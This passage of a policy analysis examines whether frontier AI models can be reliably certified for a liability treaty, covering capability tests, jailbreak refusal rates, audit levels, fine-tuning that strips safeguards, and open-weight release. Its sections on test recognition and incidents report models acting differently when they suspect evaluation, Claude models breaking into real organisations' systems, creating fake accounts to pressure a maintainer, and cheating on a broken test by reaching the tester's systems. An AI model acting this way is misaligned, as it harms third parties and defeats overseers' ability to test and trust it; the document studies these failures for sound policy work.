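Article IX(2) offers a way to increase liability for noncompliance without delaying payment to victims. In the payments case, the developer would pay its $1.5 billion cap at once and a public fund would pay the other $4.5 billion. If the developer had skipped a required test and the omission caused the error, governments could then recover up to $2.5 billion more from it, which is everything it had left. The certificate would matter only in the dispute over that recovery. However, the nuclear fund would provide only about $400 million,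 less than a tenth of what these victims would need.

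## Whether frontier AI models can be certified reliably

A body that certified frontier models would know far less about how they fail than nuclear regulators know about reactors, and under a liability treaty victims would bear the losses from some of its mistakes. Its error rate would depend on whether it certified a model's capabilities (what the model can do), its safeguards (what stops people from misusing it), its tendencies (how it behaves when left to make choices) or the developer's processes.

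### What testers can measure now

Capabilities are the easiest to test, because the tester can set a task and see whether the model completes it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and some private firms test models before release. To test hacking skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the model tries to take over. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest range, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

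*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore strong evidence of the model's ability, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public product.

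A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. If AISI had certified that GPT-5.6 Sol could not take over such a network, the certificate would have covered only the methods AISI tried, and an attacker with better tools might have got further. In an early finding on Astra, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" the company's Critical level. A certificate of safety would have to rule out that level, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

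The certifier must also choose a pass mark. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of hard hacking challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any of the elite ones. A standard that failed only models able to solve elite challenges would pass both, while a limit of 25 per cent on hard challenges would fail only Astra. The grades are a rough guide to difficulty at best, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

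Testers examine safeguards by attacking them, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with eight jailbreaks would have about an even chance that at least one worked. The attackers in the hospital case did not need a jailbreak, because each of their requests looked like routine maintenance. OpenAI also reports that its monitors now use more context for accounts it considers high-risk, which is close to the precaution the hospital's developer left out.

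A model's tendencies are harder to certify because testers want to know how it would behave in a dangerous situation but can safely observe it only in imitations of one. In a typical test, the tester might leave a password where the model could take it without permission. If the model doesn't take it, the tester has learned only how the model behaves in that scenario on that day.

An auditor can check a developer's processes, including whether it ran its tests, kept the results and let the people responsible for safety stop a release. These checks are feasible even when nobody can measure the model well, but a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model.

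### What each level of audit can find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much an outsider could safely conclude from them. At low levels the auditor relies largely on what the developer says, while at the highest level it should be able to detect deliberate deception by the developer. Ball, Trout and Weil, who disagree about liability, all contributed to the paper.

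| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
| 2 | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
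| 3 | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Highly sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only level 4 would give what they call "treaty-grade" confirmation, which they intend for governments that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. A liability treaty among friendlier countries could probably rely on a lower level.

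Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test a developer's flagship model while a riskier version runs inside the company, or test the model with settings that customers do not use. In the payments case, the banks could have connected a certified model to tools that the auditor never saw. An attacker could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

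Evaluators' access to frontier models has improved since Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, when most could only query a model from outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Earlier reviews had much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

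Deeper access can make a certificate harder to challenge in court. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. If a certificate rested on redacted evidence, the hospital network would have to rebut the certifier's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, unless the court could order the certifier to hand over the unredacted file.

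### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code of Practice

Certifiers can already audit developers against ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But the standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, and it sets no limits on what a model may do. The hospital's developer could have met the standard without the monitor if it had followed its own procedure for deciding which safeguards to buy.

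The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals more directly with frontier models. Its safety chapter commits developers to assess severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judge that developers' own policies fully cover only information security.

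The Code is voluntary, and nobody issues certificates against it. Under the AI Act, a developer may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but this is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Code also lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow it while accepting different levels of risk. A liability treaty would need common criteria, because otherwise certificates would give cautious and reckless companies the same protection.

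### How often a dangerous model would pass

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The tests catch 80 of the dangerous models and pass the other 20. They also pass 855 (95 per cent) of the 900 safe models. The certifier therefore issues 875 certificates, and about 1 in 44 goes to a dangerous model.

Now suppose that dangerous models behave better when their input looks like a test, so that the tests catch only 40 of them. The other 60 pass, the certifier issues 915 certificates, and about 1 in 15 goes to a dangerous model. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous, given its test result.

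| Result | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| Certified | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Refused | 64% | 47% |

With the weaker tests, the chance that a model is dangerous falls only from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent if it is certified, but rises to nearly half if it is refused. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. American product law also gives more weight to a breach than to compliance, though for a different reason.

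These percentages are invented, and nobody can yet supply real ones. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers need models they already know are dangerous. They can deliberately train models to misbehave, but these may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident.

The problem could be worse than the table suggests for two reasons. First, mistakes would probably be concentrated among the most capable models, which can do the most damage, because they are likely to be the best at recognising a test. Second, a developer could resubmit a model after a refusal. If attempts were independent, a dangerous model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 94 per cent chance of passing at least one of three attempts. The certifier should therefore count every attempt, including those with other certifiers.

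### Models that recognise tests

The fall from 80 to 40 per cent is an assumption, but models do notice tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its tendencies.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read their internal states. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company offers almost no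 estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A certifier would need that estimate to know whether its tests still caught 80 per cent of dangerous models or only 40 per cent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and behave differently after release, and expects more capable models to hide this better.

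The most important tests may be the easiest for a model to recognise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, an earlier model privately considered that it was being tested. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. Ordinary users rarely create these scenarios, so encountering one gives a model good reason to suspect a test.

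### Tests that reached real people

Several models misbehaved in tests during 2026, and some of the people and systems they targeted were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

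In a separate case in July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. Forkast reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs with seven models, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

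*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In this case, believing that nobody real was involved seems to have made the model more willing to attack. Recognising a test can therefore make a dangerous model either easier or harder to catch, and the 40 per cent assumption covers only the cases where it becomes harder.

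Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to think it was in a simulation. A certifier following this advice would not let a developer dismiss a failure by arguing that the model knew it was being tested.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model could earn the same pass mark through better training or through awareness of the test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two was responsible.

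Faulty tests can also distort scores. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, making it unsolvable, and the model tried to get the answer by reaching the institute's own systems through an outside server. AISI's monitor for such cheating may miss some cases, so a certifier could mistake cheating for skill.

A treaty that required tests like these would have to settle who pays if a test injures a third party. The developer made the model, but the tester may have disabled its safeguards and built a faulty test environment. If the certifier were immune, as verifiers would largely be under the FRONTIER Act, the victim might have nobody to sue.

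### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Supporters of certification can reply that regulators approve other products without being certain they are safe. If none of 3,000 people in a drug trial has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 serious reactions among the first million patients. Regulators accept that risk, watch for side effects and withdraw drugs that prove harmful.

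Certification of aircraft and drugs also began when knowledge was poor. Brundage and colleagues recount that American aviation leaders supported compulsory certification in 1926 because they thought the industry could not reach its commercial potential without it. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Waiting for perfect tests would have left both industries unregulated for decades.

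If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular harm, a drug regulator can estimate that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the drug works the same way outside the trial. A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so 3,000 clean results do not show that its risk is similarly low. Aircraft regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not confirm so low a rate, so engineers calculate it from what they know about each part. This method does not yet work for frontier models, because nobody can divide them into parts with known failure rates.

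Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest precedent for an AI model that behaves differently in tests. Their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could find it. A model, however, may learn this behaviour without its developer intending it.

Criminals also search for weaknesses in a model after release, which doesn't happen with aircraft engines. The technology changes faster too. AISI reported the first success on its small, weakly defended network only in April 2026, and by December two models had solved Zero Energy, a range AISI had expected to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A certificate based on the April tests would have been out of date by December, which is less time than a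 typical drug trial takes.

The comparison with drug approval supports certifying models before the science is complete. It gives much less support to protecting developers from liability, since American patients can generally still sue the maker of an approved drug.

### Expiry, incident reports and revocation

A certifier that cannot be sure of its first assessment can issue short-term certificates and keep checking. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year, and would carry out an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track daily changes in the product. The Institute for Security and Technology also wants control to depend less on tests before release and more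 on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Changes to a model after certification would be one common reason for a certificate to lapse.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how audits, monitoring and investigations may become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

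Incident reports help only if the developer notices the incident. Anthropic disclosed three of its four break-ins in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while collecting material for METR, the company found the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A rule like the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have done little in the months before Anthropic knew about the fourth break-in, so a treaty would need to make developers search their records as well as report what they find.

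Certification rules need to specify whether revoking a certificate removes a developer's liability protection for earlier accidents. Suppose a certificate is valid on 1 May, a model causes an accident on 10 May, and the certifier revokes the certificate on 1 June because of that accident. If revocation applied only to later accidents, the certificate would still protect the developer against claims from the victims of the 10 May accident. If it applied to earlier accidents too, developers could not rely on any certificate, and they would have a stronger reason to hide incidents. A compromise would be to apply revocation retroactively only when the developer had withheld test results or incidents that would have changed the certifier's decision.

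The certifier could also suspend a certificate for a few weeks while it investigated. Because customers such as hospitals might depend on the model, the developer could be allowed to keep it running during the suspension but lose its legal protection for new accidents. Losing that protection would give the developer a reason to cooperate quickly.

### How much legal weight a certificate can carry

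A judge sees a certificate only after an accident, which is itself evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model is 50 times as likely as a safe one to cause a serious accident. After such an accident, the chance that an uncertified model is dangerous is about 85 per cent. For a certified model, it is 54 per cent if the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models. If they catch only 40 per cent, it is 78 per cent, so the weaker certificate should change the judge's view only slightly.

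A careful developer may still produce a dangerous model through bad luck. A certificate of the developer's processes therefore deserves some weight in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, even if it proves little about the model. It deserves little weight where, as in the hospital case, the auditor never examined the precaution in dispute.

Current certification methods are not reliable enough to justify giving certified developers immunity from liability. Immunity would protect a wrongly certified developer as fully as a rightly certified one. Level 3 and 4 audits, which are the most likely to catch a developer that hides something, were not feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

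Under a liability cap, certification does not need to be quite as reliable if a compensation fund covers losses above the cap, because the fund then pays the victims when a certificate is wrong. Without a fund, victims would bear those losses themselves.

A rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took care is defensible if the treaty keeps it narrow. It should cover only the dangers the auditor tested for, end when the certificate expires, and give way to any good evidence of carelessness, including the developer's own test logs. Requiring clear and convincing proof to rebut it would be justified only if tests were more reliable than they are now. A developer that released a model after failing a required test could reasonably have to prove that it was careful, because a failure is better evidence than a pass, and the developer knew of the failure before anyone was hurt.

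## What happens to a certificate after fine-tuning or open-weight release

A certificate describes the model that the auditor tested, and most models change soon afterwards. In the payments case, the developer's own June update introduced the error, three months after the certifier approved the model. Customers change models too, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change the model.

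### Changes a certifier may never see

The developer's own updates are the easiest to handle, because the developer knows about them and can delay release until someone has tested them. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers would re-test the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, agent abilities or form of release. Two Chinese organisations wrote the framework: Concordia AI, which works on safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open models. An audit that takes months can't keep up with weekly updates, so most re-tests would have to be automatic.

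A model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. A customer might connect it to a search engine, or to agent software that lets it run code and work on a task for days, and the certifier may never hear of it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's call transcripts, and it changes the model's weights. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can repeat the refusal tests before it lets the customer use the new model.

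Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A certifier could revoke such a model's certificate, which would change the developer's legal position in later accidents, but every downloaded copy would keep working.

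### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of its training, and further training can undo this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had extra protection against it. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how complete and convincing they were. It counted only tampering that left a model's general knowledge largely intact, since a model without that knowledge would be of little use to a criminal. Tampering could push every model's score above 0.74, and the extra protection largely failed.

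Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open models have trillions. Tse and colleagues point out that altering a model of that size takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so fewer people can do it. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a firm could unknowingly publish an unsafe version of a certified model.

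Certifiers should be wary of developers' own figures for resistance to fine-tuning. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

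A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts that could bear on weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after the original training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those added safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

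Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, so a search tool could restore some of what the filter removed. None of the defences survived fine-tuning combined with supplied information. The experiment also used small models and quiz questions, so it shows little about how much practical help a frontier model could give.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question. They also cite a failed attempt at filtering for gpt-oss.

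Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the resources that tampering requires. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still need substantial resources to do so. A certificate for an open model might therefore state how much hostile training the model withstood, which a certifier can measure.

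### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a version of this in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement.

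According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training. The cuts presumably affected only that training and not what K3 already knew, which makes them a weaker measure than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Whether a certifier should pass such a model depends on what it compares the model with. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gave criminals little that they could not already download. A certifier judging K3.1 Pro on its own would see a model that can exploit four out of five flaws and that nobody can recall. It would also want to know how much it would cost someone to regain the missing 9.5 points by training the model on hacking material.

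### The European one-third test

Under the EU AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider, usually the developer. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the one-third figure is an indication of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test.

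Someone who modifies a model may not know how much computing power its original training took. In that case, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives substitute thresholds of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold becomes a provider, normally with duties that cover only the modification. If the model has systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models.

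As the Commission intended, the test spares ordinary adapters a lot of paperwork, but it would be a bad way to decide when a safety certificate is out of date. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with about 305 million, roughly 1/1,800 as many. An attacker would need about 600 times that amount to count as a provider, and most safeguards fail long before that point. Connecting a model to a search tool uses no training computation, so the test would not count it.

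Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a developer's own later training never creates a new model. That makes sense for the AI Act because the developer's duties continue. A treaty that used the same definition to decide what a certificate covers would extend K3's certificate to K3.1 Pro, which is more than twice as good at exploiting software.

### Altered products and altered aircraft

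Under the European product liability directive, a change to a product is substantial if product safety rules treat it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse. Whoever makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product, counts as its manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the change did not affect.

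The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" could cause trouble for open models. The directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A licence that expressly allows fine-tuning looks a lot like consent, and if courts agree, the first developer could remain liable for changes other people make to its model. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that also sells access to its model may not qualify.

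The AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk systems, and requires a new conformity assessment when one occurs. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the outset do not count as substantial modifications.

Aviation regulators approve many alterations separately. In the United States, the manufacturer of a certified aircraft can apply to amend its type certificate for a major change, while another company needs a supplemental type certificate. Conversion firms use supplemental certificates to turn old passenger jets into freighters. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

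This works in aviation because an engineer can usually trace which systems a new cargo door affects, and because an aircraft with an unapproved alteration cannot legally fly. Nobody can yet trace the effects of fine-tuning this way. Training a model to answer customers' questions can weaken its refusals on unrelated subjects, so a certifier would have to test the whole model again. There is also no register of altered copies.

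### Four rules applied to one attack

Suppose a Canadian developer obtains a certificate for an open-weight model that is good at hacking but refuses to help attackers. A ten-person firm in Jakarta fine-tunes it on IT-support chats and publishes its version, unaware that the model now refuses such requests much less often. Criminals download that version, use it to cause $40 million of damage to a hospital network, and disappear. The developer has enough money to cover the full loss, but the firm has only $500,000 in assets.

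Suppose the treaty also gives certified developers protection like Ball's against claims over misuse, so the network must prove gross negligence, whereas ordinary carelessness is enough against an uncertified developer. The network would argue that the developer was careless to rely on refusals when published research showed how easily they disappear.

**The certificate lapses.** If any material change ends the certificate, the developer of an open-weight model loses its protection as soon as somebody makes such a change to one copy, even for copies that nobody has altered. The network then needs to prove only carelessness. The rule works well for closed models, because only the developer can make or allow changes, and it can have the new version tested first.

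**The modifier needs its own certificate.** The treaty could hold anyone who publishes an altered version without a certificate strictly liable. The network would then easily win against the firm, but it would collect only $500,000, a little over 1 per cent of its loss. It could recover the rest only by proving that the developer was grossly negligent, which would be hard if most open developers release models the same way. A basic audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $300,000 or more, would have used up most of the firm's money. If the criminals had altered the model themselves, the network would have had nobody to sue under this rule.

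**The developer keeps its protection only for the original model.** The court has to decide whether the alteration mattered. If investigators recover the criminals' requests, this is easier for open models than for closed ones, because an expert can test both versions on the same requests. If the original refuses 90 out of 100 and the firm's version refuses 10, the network needs to prove only that the developer was careless. If both versions comply, because each request looks like routine maintenance, the developer keeps its protection. This is odd, because the developer is safer when its own model would have done the damage anyway.

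**The certifier tests foreseeable modification first.** OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached that level.

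The Canadian developer's model would have failed such a test, because it is still capable of hacking once its refusals are removed. The developer would have had to weaken the model's hacking ability, keep the weights closed, or publish them without a certificate and face ordinary claims.

The table shows whom the network could make pay without proving gross negligence, assuming that the alteration mattered.

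| Treaty rule | Criminals use the firm's version | Criminals use an unaltered copy | Developer gains from making the model hard to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate lapses | Developer, if careless | Developer, if careless | No |
| Modifier needs its own certificate | Firm, up to $500,000 | Nobody | No |
| Protection for the original only | Developer, if careless | Nobody | No |
| Foreseeable modification tested | Developer, if careless, since the model fails the test | Developer, if careless, since the model fails the test | Yes |

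Testing foreseeable modification suits open models best, because the developer has to consider whether the model would stay safe after modification while it can still decide not to publish. The weakness is that it is hard to say what is foreseeable. The weights stay the same after release, but attackers' methods and tools improve, so a model that withstood tampering in 2025 may not withstand it in 2027. The treaty could let the protection expire for later accidents, as it would for a closed model. The developer could then be held liable for a model it can no longer fix. That is harsh, but the developer knew when it published the weights that it could not take them back.

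### Would these rules shut out open developers?

Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open developers. A closed developer can always take more precautions, such as watching for misuse and blocking accounts, so a court that asks what more could have been done will always find something. For the same reason, open developers could not get a certificate that required monitoring.

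Society would also lose if every version needed an audit. Open models let outside researchers check developers' claims, hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and small firms adapt a model to languages that the big companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can inspect and adapt open models for security work. Under an audit requirement for every version, the Jakarta firm would probably give up and rent a closed American model.

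The best reply is that few models need such strict treatment. Tse and colleagues would impose the most intensive testing on open releases that go beyond the best closed models, and only light measures on those well below the frontier. The AI Act similarly exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. Ball also suggests that open models could have their own standards. Open developers can meet a requirement to test what their weights can do after tampering, and gpt-oss passed such a test.

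Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

But under a lighter rule for models that add little to what is already available, each release can look harmless next to the last one while the total risk keeps rising, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. The risk K3.1 Pro adds looks modest given that DeepSeek's model is already available, and the risk the next open model adds will look modest given K3.1 Pro. A certifier would need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

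The objection is partly right for frontier models. Some open models would fail, and their developers would lose protection that developers of equally capable closed models could keep. That difference is justified as long as the closed models' safeguards work, because criminals can strip safeguards from open models but not from closed ones. It would be much harder to justify if only some countries joined. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI are all Chinese, and if China stayed out, a Canadian open developer would bear the cost of the rule while anyone in Canada could still download K3.1 Pro.

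## Writing changing safety standards into a treaty

A treaty that protects certified developers must specify which edition of the safety standard applies. A static reference names the standard as it stood on a particular date. A dynamic reference names it "as amended", so each new edition changes the treaty's effect without a new treaty.

Suppose governments agree on an AI treaty in 2027 that protects certified developers against claims over misuse, and the standard it cites requires only the refusal tests from the hospital case. In January 2028 the standards body publishes a new edition that also requires the $300,000 monitor. The attackers strike in June 2028. Under a static reference, a developer without the monitor keeps its protection, and the hospital network bears a $40 million loss that following the new edition could have prevented. Under a dynamic reference, the developer lost its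 protection in January, even if it had ordered a monitor that week and was still installing it.

Static references can also penalise improvement. If the 2028 edition replaces an old refusal test with a better one, a developer that switches no longer complies with the 2027 edition. Dynamic references, by contrast, give the standards body power over victims' rights. If the body dropped the monitor in 2029, some victims would lose claims without any government voting on the change.

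### How the oil pollution fund updated its list

The 1971 Fund Convention listed four safety instruments, dating from 1954 to 1966, and a shipowner that breached them could lose its partial refund. Under Article 5(4), when a new convention replaced one of these instruments, the Assembly of member states could choose a date, at least six months ahead, from which the new one would apply instead. If a government rejected the change before that date, the old rule continued to apply to ships flying its flag until that government joined the new convention.

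Article 5(5) protected owners who complied early with a new rule by treating their ships as meeting the rule it was designed to replace.

The updating procedure soon needed revision. According to the IOPC Funds, the Assembly noted in November 1978 that it could not replace outdated provisions that governments had changed by ordinary amendment. An amendment counted automatically only if governments had formally classed it as important, and then only after 12 months in force. In October 1981, the Assembly concluded that amendments by the Maritime Safety Committee, which updates the SOLAS safety convention, would not meet that definition (IOPC Funds, 1981).

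It solved this in October 1985 by interpreting Article 5(4) as covering important amendments as well as new conventions (IOPC Funds (1985)). An owner who lost a refund under this reading could have objected that the article mentions only "a new Convention". An AI treaty should therefore explicitly cover amendments.

The table shows how long some of the updates took.

| Safety rule | Governments adopted it | Assembly's decision | Counted for the refund from | Delay since adoption |
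|---|---|---|---|---|
| New collision regulations | October 1972 | November 1978 | 1 June 1979 | 6 years 7 months |
| New SOLAS convention | November 1974 | March 1980 | 1 January 1981 | 6 years 2 months |
| SOLAS protocol | February 1978 | October 1981 | 1 May 1982 | 4 years 2 months |
| SOLAS amendments | November 1981 | October 1985 | 1 May 1986 | 4 years 5 months |
| SOLAS amendments | June 1983 | October 1986 | 1 May 1987 | 3 years 10 months |
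| SOLAS amendments | April 1989 | October 1991 | 15 April 1992 | 3 years |
| SOLAS amendments | May 1995 | October 1996 | 1 May 1997 | Just under 2 years |

The 1978 protocol followed a series of tanker accidents. Most of the delay came from waiting for enough governments to ratify it, which took until May 1981. The Fund's procedure then added a year.

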